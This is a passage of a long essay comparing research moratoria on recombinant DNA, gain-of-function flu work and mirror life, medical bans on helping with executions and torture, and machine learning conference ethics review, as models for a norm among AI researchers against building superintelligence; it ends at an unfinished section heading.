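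In 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at American government laboratories, hundreds of scientists signed a statement by the Cambridge Working Group calling for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses. A rival group, Scientists for Science, defended the research. That October the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review, which later approved projects by both Fouchier and Kawaoka.

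The U.S. government reversed its policy again in July 2026, when *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways. Applicants must state in writing whether a project might count. A scientist who fails to notice and report that a project has become dangerous can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, which the government says it would need further legislation to restrict. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the ban will weaken preparation for outbreaks. After 14 years, virologists still have no shared norm on this work, and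 what they may do depends largely on who funds them.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody can build one yet, but some scientists wanted to, partly from curiosity and partly because mirror cells might make long-lasting drugs. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to design and build mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

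In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had held mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had doubted that the bacteria could be very dangerous until their analysis changed their minds. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might hardly respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. A hardy strain might therefore spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

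Mirror bacteria could be engineered to need a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but the scientists argued that somebody else could fairly easily remove this safeguard once such a strain existed. They also thought little would be lost by not making mirror bacteria, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror cells.

Adamala and colleagues recommended that:

- nobody should be allowed to do research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders should say that they won't support it;
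- steps should be taken to stop anyone making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell;
- governments and others should consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA;
- research on individual mirror molecules should continue without new restrictions, as should most work on synthetic cells of the ordinary kind.

They invited others to prove them wrong and would drop the ban if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

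Two people who helped write the warning reported in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted (Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*). After a meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The J. Craig Venter Institute, which had made the first bacterium with a synthetic genome, also supported a halt (JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*). Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. The US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the warning, and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (National Academies, 2026).

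The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of mirror life extraordinarily high in March 2026, and UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium that year. The US policy issued in July classes creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies can't fund. But no binding global ban exists, and privately funded work escapes many of the restrictions, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by hosts of a September meeting in Singapore.

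Scientists also disagree about how early on the path to a mirror cell they should stop. Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, while work on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells continues. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell from non-living parts that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but the same skills would help someone build one. So far the moratorium has only ruled out something nobody could yet do, and it will not be properly tested until a mirror cell is a few years' work away.

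### Would the same conditions hold in AI?

The proposer of the conditional pledge acknowledged that AI researchers and mirror-life biologists differ in many ways. Some of the circumstances that helped the biologists also exist in AI, but the most useful ones do not.

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974, and even fewer were later working towards mirror cells, so most of the key researchers knew each other. Frontier AI is also concentrated, since only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, and their chief executives could meet in one room. But these companies employ far too many researchers to settle anything face to face, and they compete with each other and with the companies close behind them.

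Public funding made the biologists' promises enforceable. NIH could turn the Asilomar proposals into grant conditions because most molecular biologists depended on grants, and US agencies could keep Kawaoka from restarting his H5N1 work after the scientists had ended their own moratorium. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so no grant-maker can impose such conditions on OpenAI or Anthropic. A government would need a law to restrict them, as it would to restrict privately funded virus research.

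Biologists had no product to protect in 1974. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and in 1977 the company made its first human protein in bacteria, using synthetic DNA that the NIH rules didn't cover. Berg argued in *Nature* in 2008 that the first scientists to raise the alarm could speak freely because they worked for public institutions, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. AI researchers are in the same position as those successors, because their employers already sell the models they are trying to make more capable, and many of the staff own shares.

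The capability to create mirror life was at least a decade away when scientists warned against it, so nobody had to abandon a nearly finished project. Scientists have also held off on work within their reach. In 1974, biologists postponed recombinant DNA experiments that they could have done within months, but the delay was for less than a year and a meeting was already planned. A ban on superintelligence until someone knows how to control it might last for decades, and some AI developers expect to build it within a few years. A rival's head start also matters more if AI systems can soon improve themselves.

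Biologists could also stop a small part of their field and keep the rest. A chemist can make a mirror protein for a drug without making a mirror cell, and can tell the two apart. In AI, the same training run can produce a better coding assistant and a step towards superintelligence. Supporters of a ban reply that companies could stop only the largest general training runs and the automation of AI research, while still selling today's models and building specialised systems, such as ones for designing drugs. That would preserve most current uses of AI, but it would stop companies from doing the work their investors are paying for. Researchers also have no agreed test for when a model is too close to superintelligence.

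Agreement among the pioneers may have mattered as much as any of this. The scientists who had most wanted to build mirror life became convinced that it was too dangerous, and no prominent group argued for going ahead. Fouchier and Kawaoka never reached that conclusion about their flu experiments, because they believed the work protected people from pandemics. AI is closer to the flu case, since many of the people building frontier models also think their work makes the world safer. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 also resembled the flu researchers' pause, because in both cases the people doing the work chose what to stop and when to restart.

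### Asilomar for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar to discuss how to make AI beneficial. The organisers published 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers, including Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, later signed the Asilomar AI Principles. The signers agreed that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that systems able to improve themselves recursively need strict safety and control measures, and that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

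The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles had a wider agenda than the biologists of 1975, covering privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons, so the charge of ignoring social questions fits them less well. But they didn't name any experiments to postpone or set levels of precaution that a funder could have copied into its rules. The 1975 recommendations had specified which experiments needed an air lock, whereas someone running an AI training project in 2017 could sign all 23 principles without changing anything about the project. Critics of the first Asilomar meeting could also repeat one complaint, that an invited group had written the principles for everyone else.

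In March 2023 the institute published an open letter that began by citing the Asilomar AI Principles and called on all labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, but no frontier lab agreed to the pause. Berg's letter had worked partly because its signers were the people who would otherwise have done the experiments. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

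## Medicine: bans on taking part in executions and torture, backed by a licence

The flu researchers who ended their own moratorium in 2013 had little to fear beyond the loss of a grant. A doctor who breaks the profession's rules can lose the right to work. This is the strongest sanction a profession has against its own members, and American medicine has tried to use it against doctors who help to execute prisoners. Three kinds of body are involved:

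- Professional associations, such as the American Medical Association (AMA), write codes of ethics. Doctors choose whether to join, and one whom the association expels can go on practising.
- State medical boards issue the licence that every doctor needs. State legislatures create these boards and decide what they may punish.
- Specialty boards are private bodies that certify doctors in a field such as anaesthesia. The law does not require their certificates, but most hospitals do.

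A state medical board usually acts only after someone complains. It then investigates and can dismiss the complaint, reprimand the doctor, or suspend or revoke the licence. An association's code has no legal force unless a board or legislature adopts it. The law professor Ty Alper reviewed the rules of all 50 states for *The Role of State Medical Boards In Regulating Physician Participation In Executions* (2009) and found that only seven states with the death penalty had explicitly written the AMA's guidelines into their own.

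### What the code forbids, act by act

American states began to want doctors at executions when they adopted lethal injection. In 1977 Stanley Deutsch, who chaired the anaesthesiology department at the University of Oklahoma, devised a three-drug sequence: an anaesthetic, a paralytic, and potassium chloride to stop the heart. The surgeon Atul Gawande, in *When Law and Ethics Collide* (2006), explains that officials liked the method because it made an execution resemble a familiar medical procedure and they could ask doctors and nurses for help. The AMA passed a resolution against doctors taking part in 1980, two years before any state used the drugs.

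The American Medical Association's current rule, *Capital Punishment*, prohibits any act that would directly cause the prisoner's death, help someone else cause it, or automatically set off the execution. It gives examples, many of them in pairs.

| Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|
| Giving tranquillisers as part of the execution procedure | Giving a tranquilliser beforehand to a prisoner who asks for one |
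| Monitoring vital signs, even remotely | Certifying death after somebody else has declared it |
| Attending as a doctor | Attending in a wholly non-professional capacity |
| Treating a mentally incompetent prisoner to make him fit for execution | Treating such a prisoner to relieve extreme suffering |

For lethal injections, doctors also may not choose the injection site, start the drip, prepare the drugs, test the equipment or advise the team. A doctor who reads the list can tell in advance whether a request is prohibited. The World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on Prohibition of Physician Participation in Capital Punishment* (2018) is stricter and rules out every step, including planning an execution and training the people who carry it out. But the WMA is a federation of national associations and can only ask them to pass this on to their members.

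Neither body asks doctors to oppose the death penalty. Gawande thought that some murderers deserved to die but believed doctors should have no part in killing them. He argued that the public lets doctors drug people and put needles into them because they do it for the patient's benefit, and that doctors who use those skills to help the state punish people put the public's trust at risk. Doctors who disagree about the death penalty can therefore agree on the rule.

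### Executions that stopped for want of a doctor

In February 2006 a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, examined California's plan to execute Michael Morales, a convicted murderer. Logs showed that six of the last eight prisoners the state had executed were still breathing when technicians gave the paralytic, so they may have been conscious while they suffocated. Fogel told the state to have an anaesthetist check that Morales was unconscious, or to use the anaesthetic alone.

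The AMA and the anaesthetists' society protested at once, but prison officials found two willing anaesthetists within two days. The court let them stay anonymous. An appeals court then also required the anaesthetists to give more medication themselves if Morales woke or was in pain, and both withdrew. In a statement read out by a prison spokesman and broadcast by New Hampshire Public Radio (2006), they objected to a possible duty to intervene personally.

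Fogel next offered to let a licensed medical professional inject only the anaesthetic, from inside the execution chamber. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State Halts Execution to Review Procedure*, the state could find nobody to do it, and the warden thought it unethical even to ask someone who might be putting their licence at risk. The state called off the execution two hours before its rescheduled time. The two anaesthetists had agreed to take part despite the AMA's protest and withdrew only when their job changed from watching to injecting, so their own view of what was acceptable probably mattered more to them than the code did. The warden, however, was worried about a licensing penalty that no board had yet imposed on anyone.

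In January 2007, North Carolina's medical board said that doctors who did anything to help with an execution could face discipline. It would not punish them for merely being present, because state law required a doctor to attend. The state then adopted a procedure under which a doctor had to monitor the prisoner for signs of pain. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the state told a court in March that it could not execute Allen Holman because no doctor would risk being disciplined.

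The state's prison department sued, and in 2009 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled four to three that the board had exceeded its authority. A 1909 law required the prison doctor's presence, and the majority thought it absurd that the law would require the doctor only to be in the room. The American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009) describes the board's policy as the only one of its kind in the country, and quotes the AMA's president objecting that a court was setting doctors' ethics. The North Carolina General Assembly has since amended the medical practice law so that helping with an execution does not count as practising medicine. The North Carolina Medical Board's *Position Statements* (2026) no longer include one on executions.

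North Carolina has not executed anyone since August 2006. Some writers credit the medical board, while the Clearinghouse attributes the pause to unrelated reasons. The board's threat stopped the Holman execution, but it does not explain the years after the court struck it down, when lawsuits over the drugs and racial bias held up executions.

A private body could make the threat without a legislature's permission. In February 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies the country's anaesthetists, adopted the AMA's rule and its definition of participation. Under the policy, set out in the board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014), an anaesthetist who takes part "may" lose certification. Press reports, such as KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections*, treated expulsion as automatic. Whether or not it was automatic,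 an anaesthetist with a hospital career would have a lot to lose.

Some people who disapproved of doctors taking part in executions thought this went too far. Stephen Smith, then president of Missouri's society of anaesthetists, told Missourinet (2010) that he agreed with the board's stance but did not think it should punish a legal act. The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) summarises an article by two ethicists who argued that private groups like the AMA may censure or expel members, but a certifying body should not take away a doctor's credentials for taking part.

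### The doctors who took part anyway

Most American doctors around 2000 did not share the AMA's view and had never heard of its rule. Farber, Davis and colleagues (2000), in *Physicians' attitudes about involvement in lethal injection for capital punishment*, asked doctors about eight acts that the AMA forbids and four that it allows. Of the 482 who replied, 80% thought at least one forbidden act was acceptable and 34% approved of all eight. Injecting the lethal drugs was acceptable to 43%.

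Farber's group then asked 1,000 randomly chosen practising doctors whether they would take part in lethal injections themselves. In *Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection* (2001), 41% of those who answered would perform at least one forbidden act and 25% would perform five or more. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject. Doctors who supported the death penalty or felt a duty to society were more willing to take part.

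About half the doctors in the first survey did not reply, and saying yes on a form is easier than starting a drip at an execution. The surveys also predate the Morales case and the anaesthetists' policy, which made the rule better known. But if 97% of a profession has not heard of a rule, its members are unlikely to think less of a colleague who breaks it. Farber and colleagues suggested that a lack of stigma within the profession might have allowed doctors to take part.

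Gawande found 15 medical professionals who had helped with executions, and four doctors and a nurse agreed to talk. Those five had helped with at least 45 executions between them. Most said the role had crept up on them. "Dr. A", a respected small-town physician, agreed to watch a heart monitor as a favour to a prison warden who was his patient. When technicians could not find a vein, he put in the drip himself. For one prisoner he placed a line in a large vein near the collarbone, using sterile gloves and antiseptic out of habit.

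A court case made Dr. A's role public, and one day he found a sign on his clinic door that read "THE KILLER DOCTOR". Somebody challenged his licence, but the state board upheld it because state law permitted what he had done. He said that 90% of his patients supported him, but he gave up executions. He had not known about the AMA's rule and told Gawande that he would never have become involved if he had.

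"Dr. B", who had attended about 30 executions, looked up the rule after his first. It then allowed him to pronounce a prisoner dead, so he kept attending but stayed away from the monitors and refused to give advice. The execution team found other people to do the tasks he refused. "Dr. C", who worked for a prison, regarded executions as part of the job.

The fourth doctor, Carlo Musso, knew the rule and opposed the death penalty, but he had helped with six executions in Georgia. He compared a condemned prisoner to a patient dying of cancer, "except his cancer is a court order", and thought it wrong to abandon him. He gave his share of the team's $18,000 fee to a children's shelter. Gawande answered that the prisoner is not really a patient, since he can't refuse the doctor's care, and that the doctor's help mainly serves the government.

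Publicity about the code might have kept Dr. A from taking part in executions, and it did limit what Dr. B would do. It could not have changed Musso's mind, because he was acting on his conscience. His reasoning resembles Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier of AI development.

### Discipline, methods and numbers

The associations and boards have hardly ever punished anyone for taking part in an execution.

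| Body | What it can take away | Known use over executions |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | Membership | One member expelled by 2007 |
| State medical boards | The licence to practise | No doctor disciplined by 2010 |
| American Board of Anesthesiology | Certification | No publicly known case |

American Medical News (2010) reported the expulsion. Death Penalty News (2010), drawing on Alper's study, reported that no medical board had disciplined a doctor for taking part in an execution and that this was unlikely to change. The main reason is state law. Black and Sade (2007), in *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, counted 17 states that required doctors to take part and 18 that permitted it. According to Relias Media's *MDs who observe executions challenged*, medical boards in Georgia and Kentucky dismissed complaints from campaigners. The Kentucky complaint was against the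 governor, a doctor who had signed a death warrant, and the board ruled that he had acted as governor rather than as a doctor.

Secrecy also protects doctors who take part in executions. Many states promise anonymity to the people who carry them out. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Missouri complained to the anaesthetists' board, a spokeswoman replied that the board could not act without the doctor's name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors assist in executions despite ethics rules* (2014).

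Drug companies probably did more than doctors to change how states execute prisoners. The American manufacturer of sodium thiopental, the usual anaesthetic, stopped making it in 2009, and Britain then blocked exports for executions. States switched to pentobarbital until its Danish maker, Lundbeck, barred that use too in 2011. Some states then turned to other drugs, and some to other methods. Alabama began to execute prisoners with nitrogen gas in 2024, South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025, and Idaho made the firing squad its main method from July 2026. These methods need less medical skill, so doctors' refusal to take part matters less to the states that use them.

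Executions in the United States fell from 98 in 1999 to 11 in 2021, then rose to 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, 19 of them in Florida. The AMA's rule barely changed over that time, so it explains neither the fall nor the rise.

A failed execution in Tennessee in May 2026 has revived the argument. The doctor the state had hired tried for an hour but could not find a vein for Tony Carruthers's lethal injection, and the governor gave Carruthers a year's reprieve. His sister has filed an ethics complaint against the doctor, the Memphis Flyer reports. About 40 doctors and other medical professionals asked the governor to pause executions but not to end them, according to News From The States. They want the state to find a way to carry out executions without doctors and nurses.

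Medicine's rule is meant to keep doctors out of executions, and it can succeed while the executions continue. Researchers who refuse to build superintelligence mostly want nobody to build it, so a rule that only kept their own profession from taking part would fail by their standards.

### Torture, and a profession that gave way

Medicine's ban on torture has firmer support in law, since torture is illegal almost everywhere. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Tokyo (1975) forbids doctors to condone torture, take part in it, supply premises, instruments, substances or knowledge for it, or be present while it happens. The association's Declaration of Hamburg (1997) repeats that no reason can justify taking part and promises support to doctors who refuse.

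American psychologists had no such clear rule when the CIA began interrogating suspected terrorists after the attacks of September 2001. James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, psychologists who had helped train American airmen to withstand capture, designed the agency's programme of harsh methods and helped carry it out. The methods included waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel that he is drowning. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2014 that the CIA had paid the psychologists' company $81 million.

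In 2005 the American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists, set up a task force on ethics and national security. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. Over one weekend in June they agreed that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations and help keep them safe and legal. The board adopted their report within days, without waiting for the association's larger council to vote. The association's ethics code already let psychologists follow the law or orders when these conflicted irreconcilably with the code.

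In 2006 the AMA and the American Psychiatric Association ruled that their members should not directly take part in interrogations. The Pentagon responded that it would rather use psychologists, so the doctors' refusal gave psychologists more work and influence.

Psychologists who objected tried to overturn the policy from inside the association. In 2008 they won a membership referendum, with 59% of the vote, to bar psychologists from working in places that violated international law unless they worked for detainees or human rights groups. The leadership did little to carry it out. After the journalist James Risen accused the association of colluding with the government, its board hired a lawyer, David Hoffman, to investigate.

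Hoffman reported in July 2015 that association officials had coordinated with the Defense Department to keep the ethical guidelines no tighter than the department wanted. He thought their main motive was to please the department, a very large employer of psychologists. He concluded that they had good reason to suspect abuse and avoided finding out, though he did not find that they knew of the CIA's programme at the time. Several of the people he criticised disputed his findings and sued for defamation.

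A month later the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. In response, the military soon cut back psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo. But the ban came a decade after the task force met and years after the CIA had stopped waterboarding prisoners. No psychologist is known to have lost a licence over the interrogations, and the Texas board dismissed a complaint against Mitchell.

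The government did not need to threaten the psychologists' association, because many members worked for the government and the officials who wrote the association's rules wanted to stay on good terms with it. Any organization that wrote rules for AI researchers today would have the same problem, because the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that train them.

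### Machine learning has no licence to lose

Nobody needs a licence to train a neural network, and no board hears complaints about people who do. The closest thing to a shared code of ethics is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists, which revised it in 2018. Under it, members should avoid harm and take extraordinary care to identify the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it often or not deploy it.

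Taken seriously, that last rule would already restrict the release of many frontier models. But it covers only deployment, and a dangerous system might do harm before then, inside the company that trained it. The worst penalty is expulsion from the ACM, and researchers at frontier labs do not need to be members.

In *The Future Computed* (2018), Microsoft's Brad Smith and Harry Shum asked whether programmers should swear something like doctors' Hippocratic oath, and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, drafted one. Like the scientists' oath that Rotblat wanted, it relies on people to judge their own conduct. Doctors swear oaths too, but a licensing board can also stop a bad doctor from practising.

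Doctors also have patients, and had agreed on a duty to them long before anyone invented lethal injection. The AMA applied that duty to a new case. Most of an AI researcher's work affects people they will never meet, and the duty would be to everyone, including people who want the benefits of superintelligence soon. Researchers disagree about how dangerous the work is, so a code that forbade it would have to settle that disagreement.

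Supporters of a binding code could avoid part of this problem by copying the form of the AMA's rule, which lists specific acts and takes no position on the death penalty. A code for AI could likewise list acts without taking a position on whether superintelligence would be good. It might forbid starting a training run above a given size before outside evaluators had approved the safeguards, or letting a model design its successor without human review. It could expressly allow testing, work on specialised systems and research on how models reason. An engineer could then tell whether a request was forbidden without first deciding whether it counted as capabilities or safety research.

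A licence would also help people who already want to refuse. An engineer who says "I would lose my licence" does not have to accuse the boss of gambling with people's lives, and some bosses, like the warden in California, would not ask. The sanction would still apply at other companies, so an engineer could not avoid it by moving to a more congenial lab.

A ban may also work better in AI than in medicine, because a frontier lab needs far more people than an execution does. The United States has roughly a million doctors. If one in a thousand would help with executions, the states have 1,000 to choose from, and they need very few. Suppose 50,000 people have the skills to work on frontier models. If one in a thousand were willing, that would be 50 people, too few to run a frontier lab. If one in ten were willing, those 5,000 people would probably staff only one or two labs. A rule could therefore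 slow AI development without persuading everybody, if it deterred the great majority. This advantage would shrink if AI systems took over more of the research, since they need no licence.

The arguments against licensing are still strong. Licensing requires a law, and a legislature that wanted to stay ahead of China could exempt work on superintelligence, much as North Carolina's did for executions. An American board could not discipline engineers in China. Licensing would make it harder for students, academics and independent critics to work on AI, while the largest companies could easily pay for the exams and paperwork. And if lab employees filled the board, they might write rules that suited their employers, as the psychologists' task force did.

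Governments could license the companies or their models instead, as Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee in May 2023. Regulators would then not have to decide which of several hundred engineers was responsible for a training run. But this would not give an individual engineer grounds for refusing unless the law also made individuals answerable. American nuclear regulators license both the power plants and the people who operate their reactors.

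Medicine took 30 years to attach a penalty to its rule against taking part in executions. The AMA condemned doctors' participation in 1980, and the anaesthetists' board first threatened to revoke certificates for it in 2010. Machine learning does not yet have an equivalent of the 1980 resolution.

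## Conference ethics review and impact statements in machine learning

Machine learning has no licensing board, but volunteers from the field decide which papers its conferences accept. Academics present their results mainly at these conferences, not in journals. NeurIPS (2025), one of the largest, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions and drew about 26,000 people. ICML is another general conference, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs several on language. A few papers at these meetings can get a student a good job, so a rule about which papers the conferences accept could help enforce a norm.

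### From the impact statement to the checklist

In 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do as well as the good. NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, requiring every submission to include a statement of its broader impact that covered ethical aspects and future consequences for society, positive and negative. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), the ordinary reviewers were to judge only technical merit. Papers they flagged for ethical concerns went to a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics, who also had to approve them.

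NeurIPS (2021) replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Authors could discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine. The organisers told reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms.

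The procedure in 2026, as NeurIPS (2026) sets it out in its handbook, is as follows:

1. Authors complete the checklist. Answering "no" is typically not a reason for rejection.
2. A technical reviewer or area chair (the person who oversees a batch of papers) can flag a major ethical concern. The form offers eight areas: human subjects; privacy, copyright and consent; the quality of data; safety and security; discrimination; deception and harassment; the environment; and human rights, including surveillance.
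3. Ethics reviewers, who volunteer for up to five papers each, comment and suggest changes. The authors can reply.
4. The reviewers and area chair weigh these comments. Only the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds, and they do so only in extreme cases.

NeurIPS bases its ethics review on a code of ethics that it drafted in 2022 and published in 2023. Most of the code covers what authors should consider or disclose, but it also bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. The handbook allows the organisers to revoke a publication, inform sister conferences and write to the author's institution. But NeurIPS (2026) describes the ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" in its call for ethics reviewers. In the past, authors whose papers the chairs rejected received guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

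### How many papers the reviewers stopped

The chairs have published figures for several years, though they counted different things.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged or reviewed for ethics | Outcome on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 flagged | 1 rejected, 8 accepted on conditions |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 flagged | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
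| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 flagged | Not given |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 flagged | Not given |

The 2020 NeurIPS outcomes come from the program chairs' account, reproduced on the blog Computational Complexity (2021). Few papers received ethics review that year because the chairs sent on only flagged papers with strong technical reviews. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, but the chairs counted four such rejections. In 2021 every flagged paper went to ethics reviewers, including those that would have been rejected anyway. Over the two years the chairs rejected five of about 18,600 main-track papers on ethical grounds, or one in 3,700.

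Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* how haphazard the ethics flagging was. Only 8 papers had a flag from more than one reviewer. That year NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees to see how often their decisions agreed. One committee flagged 23 of the papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

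The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. By the chairs' figures, when two reviewers read the same paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases and they disagreed in about 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers only because they disliked them. The chairs also had to search the submissions for terms such as the names of withdrawn datasets, and found problems that nobody had flagged.

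In 2022 the NeurIPS chairs received more than 112 flags without explanation. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 main-track papers that reviewers flagged. Among 81 flagged papers about datasets, they confirmed problems in 31 and thought four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Their total of 500 flagged papers is higher than the 474 that NeurIPS (2023) later gave for the same year.

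The 2023 NeurIPS chairs took a fall in the share of papers flagged for ethics review, from 4.37% to 3.77%, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2024 the share rose to 5.48% (NeurIPS, 2024). Researchers probably did not become more careful and then less careful within two years, and changes to the form or to reviewers' habits could move the figure just as easily.

### ICML and the ACL conferences

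ICML has borrowed much of the NeurIPS system and refers its reviewers to the NeurIPS guidelines. In 2025, reviewers could also flag possible breaches of the law, including the EU's AI Act, and ICML expected authors who trained models on copyrighted material to discuss it in their impact statement. ICML made this statement compulsory in 2024, three years after NeurIPS dropped its own requirement. It also supplied a stock text for authors with nothing particular to raise, which says that the paper aims to advance machine learning and that none of its possible consequences needs highlighting. Anyone who wants authors to have to justify advances in capability would first have to change that default.

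Authors submit papers to a pool of reviewers shared by the ACL conferences, then "commit" each reviewed paper to a particular conference. They also fill in a checklist on responsible research. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) records that reviewers flagged 391 papers in 2024, of which the ethics chairs thought 75 needed a full ethics review. Authors withdrew about 20 of these or the organisers rejected them early. The ethics committee found major issues in 27 of the rest and recommended rejecting four more. Authors committed one of those four to ACL's main annual conference, which rejected it. They also committed seven papers with major issues, and the conference accepted three after the authors responded.

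Earlier figures from the association's North American branch are similar. NAACL (2021) sent 143 of its 1,797 main-track submissions to an ethics committee. Across all tracks, seven papers received conditional acceptance, and six of them were eventually published. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), most of the conditions concerned how the studies had handled human subjects, for instance whether a review board had approved the work.

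The ACL chairs also recommended that researchers who find a weakness in a company's model tell the company before they publish, so that it has a chance to fix the problem. This custom comes from computer security. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) studied how such customs developed in security research, using the calls for papers and review forms of its four leading conferences, interviews with 20 researchers, and a keyword search of papers from 2000 to 2024. Security researchers had reason to develop such rules, because their papers can amount to instructions for an attack. The rule is also easy to follow, since it specifies whom to tell and when.

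### What authors wrote when they had to

The 2020 statements are still the best record of what machine learning researchers say when a conference requires all of them to write about consequences. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, by Priyanka Nanayakkara and two colleagues, sorts a sample of the statements by theme. It covers how researchers described consequences (as good or bad, specific or vague, certain or doubtful) and what they suggested doing about the bad ones. It highlights bias, privacy, jobs and the environment.

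Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all of the nearly 1,900 papers at the 2020 conference and added the authors' type of employer, country and subject. They measured how far authors engaged with the task and whether they discussed harms as well as benefits. They concluded that a conference needs to give authors a reason to take the statements seriously, tell them clearly what it expects, and let people discuss the results in public.

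Carina Prunkl and colleagues, among them Jan Leike, who later resigned from OpenAI, studied the new rule rather than the statements themselves. They compared it with older ones, such as the committees that approve experiments on people and the impact sections in grant applications. They worried that authors lacked guidance, had little time and might feel pressure from their institutions to play down harms. They also pointed out that the effects of research are hard to predict. Even so, they thought the requirement might strengthen norms of responsible research.

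*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* covers 231 impact statements from 2021, when they had become optional, and all public ethics reviews. It describes whether authors presented themselves as able to prevent harm, and whom they held responsible for preventing it. This matters for a norm of refusal because an author who thinks harm depends entirely on a method's users has no reason to leave the method unpublished, let alone to stop working on it.

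### Stanford's review before the money

Conferences review papers after the research is finished. Stanford University asked the same questions at the funding stage through its Ethics and Society Review, which it piloted on a grant programme for AI research in 2020. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. A panel of professors from different fields then discussed the plan with them, and applicants received no money until the process was complete. Luccioni and colleagues mention Stanford among the institutions that cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus for their own.

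Michael Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. All the researchers who answered their survey were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. The survey was small, so the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve the people affected, military or criminal use, and unrepresentative data.

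The Stanford scheme depends on grants, as the NIH rules on recombinant DNA did, so it does not apply to frontier labs. It could still affect what professors and students work on before some of them join a lab, and whether they get used to asking ethical questions about their research.

### Whether reviewers would object to superintelligence

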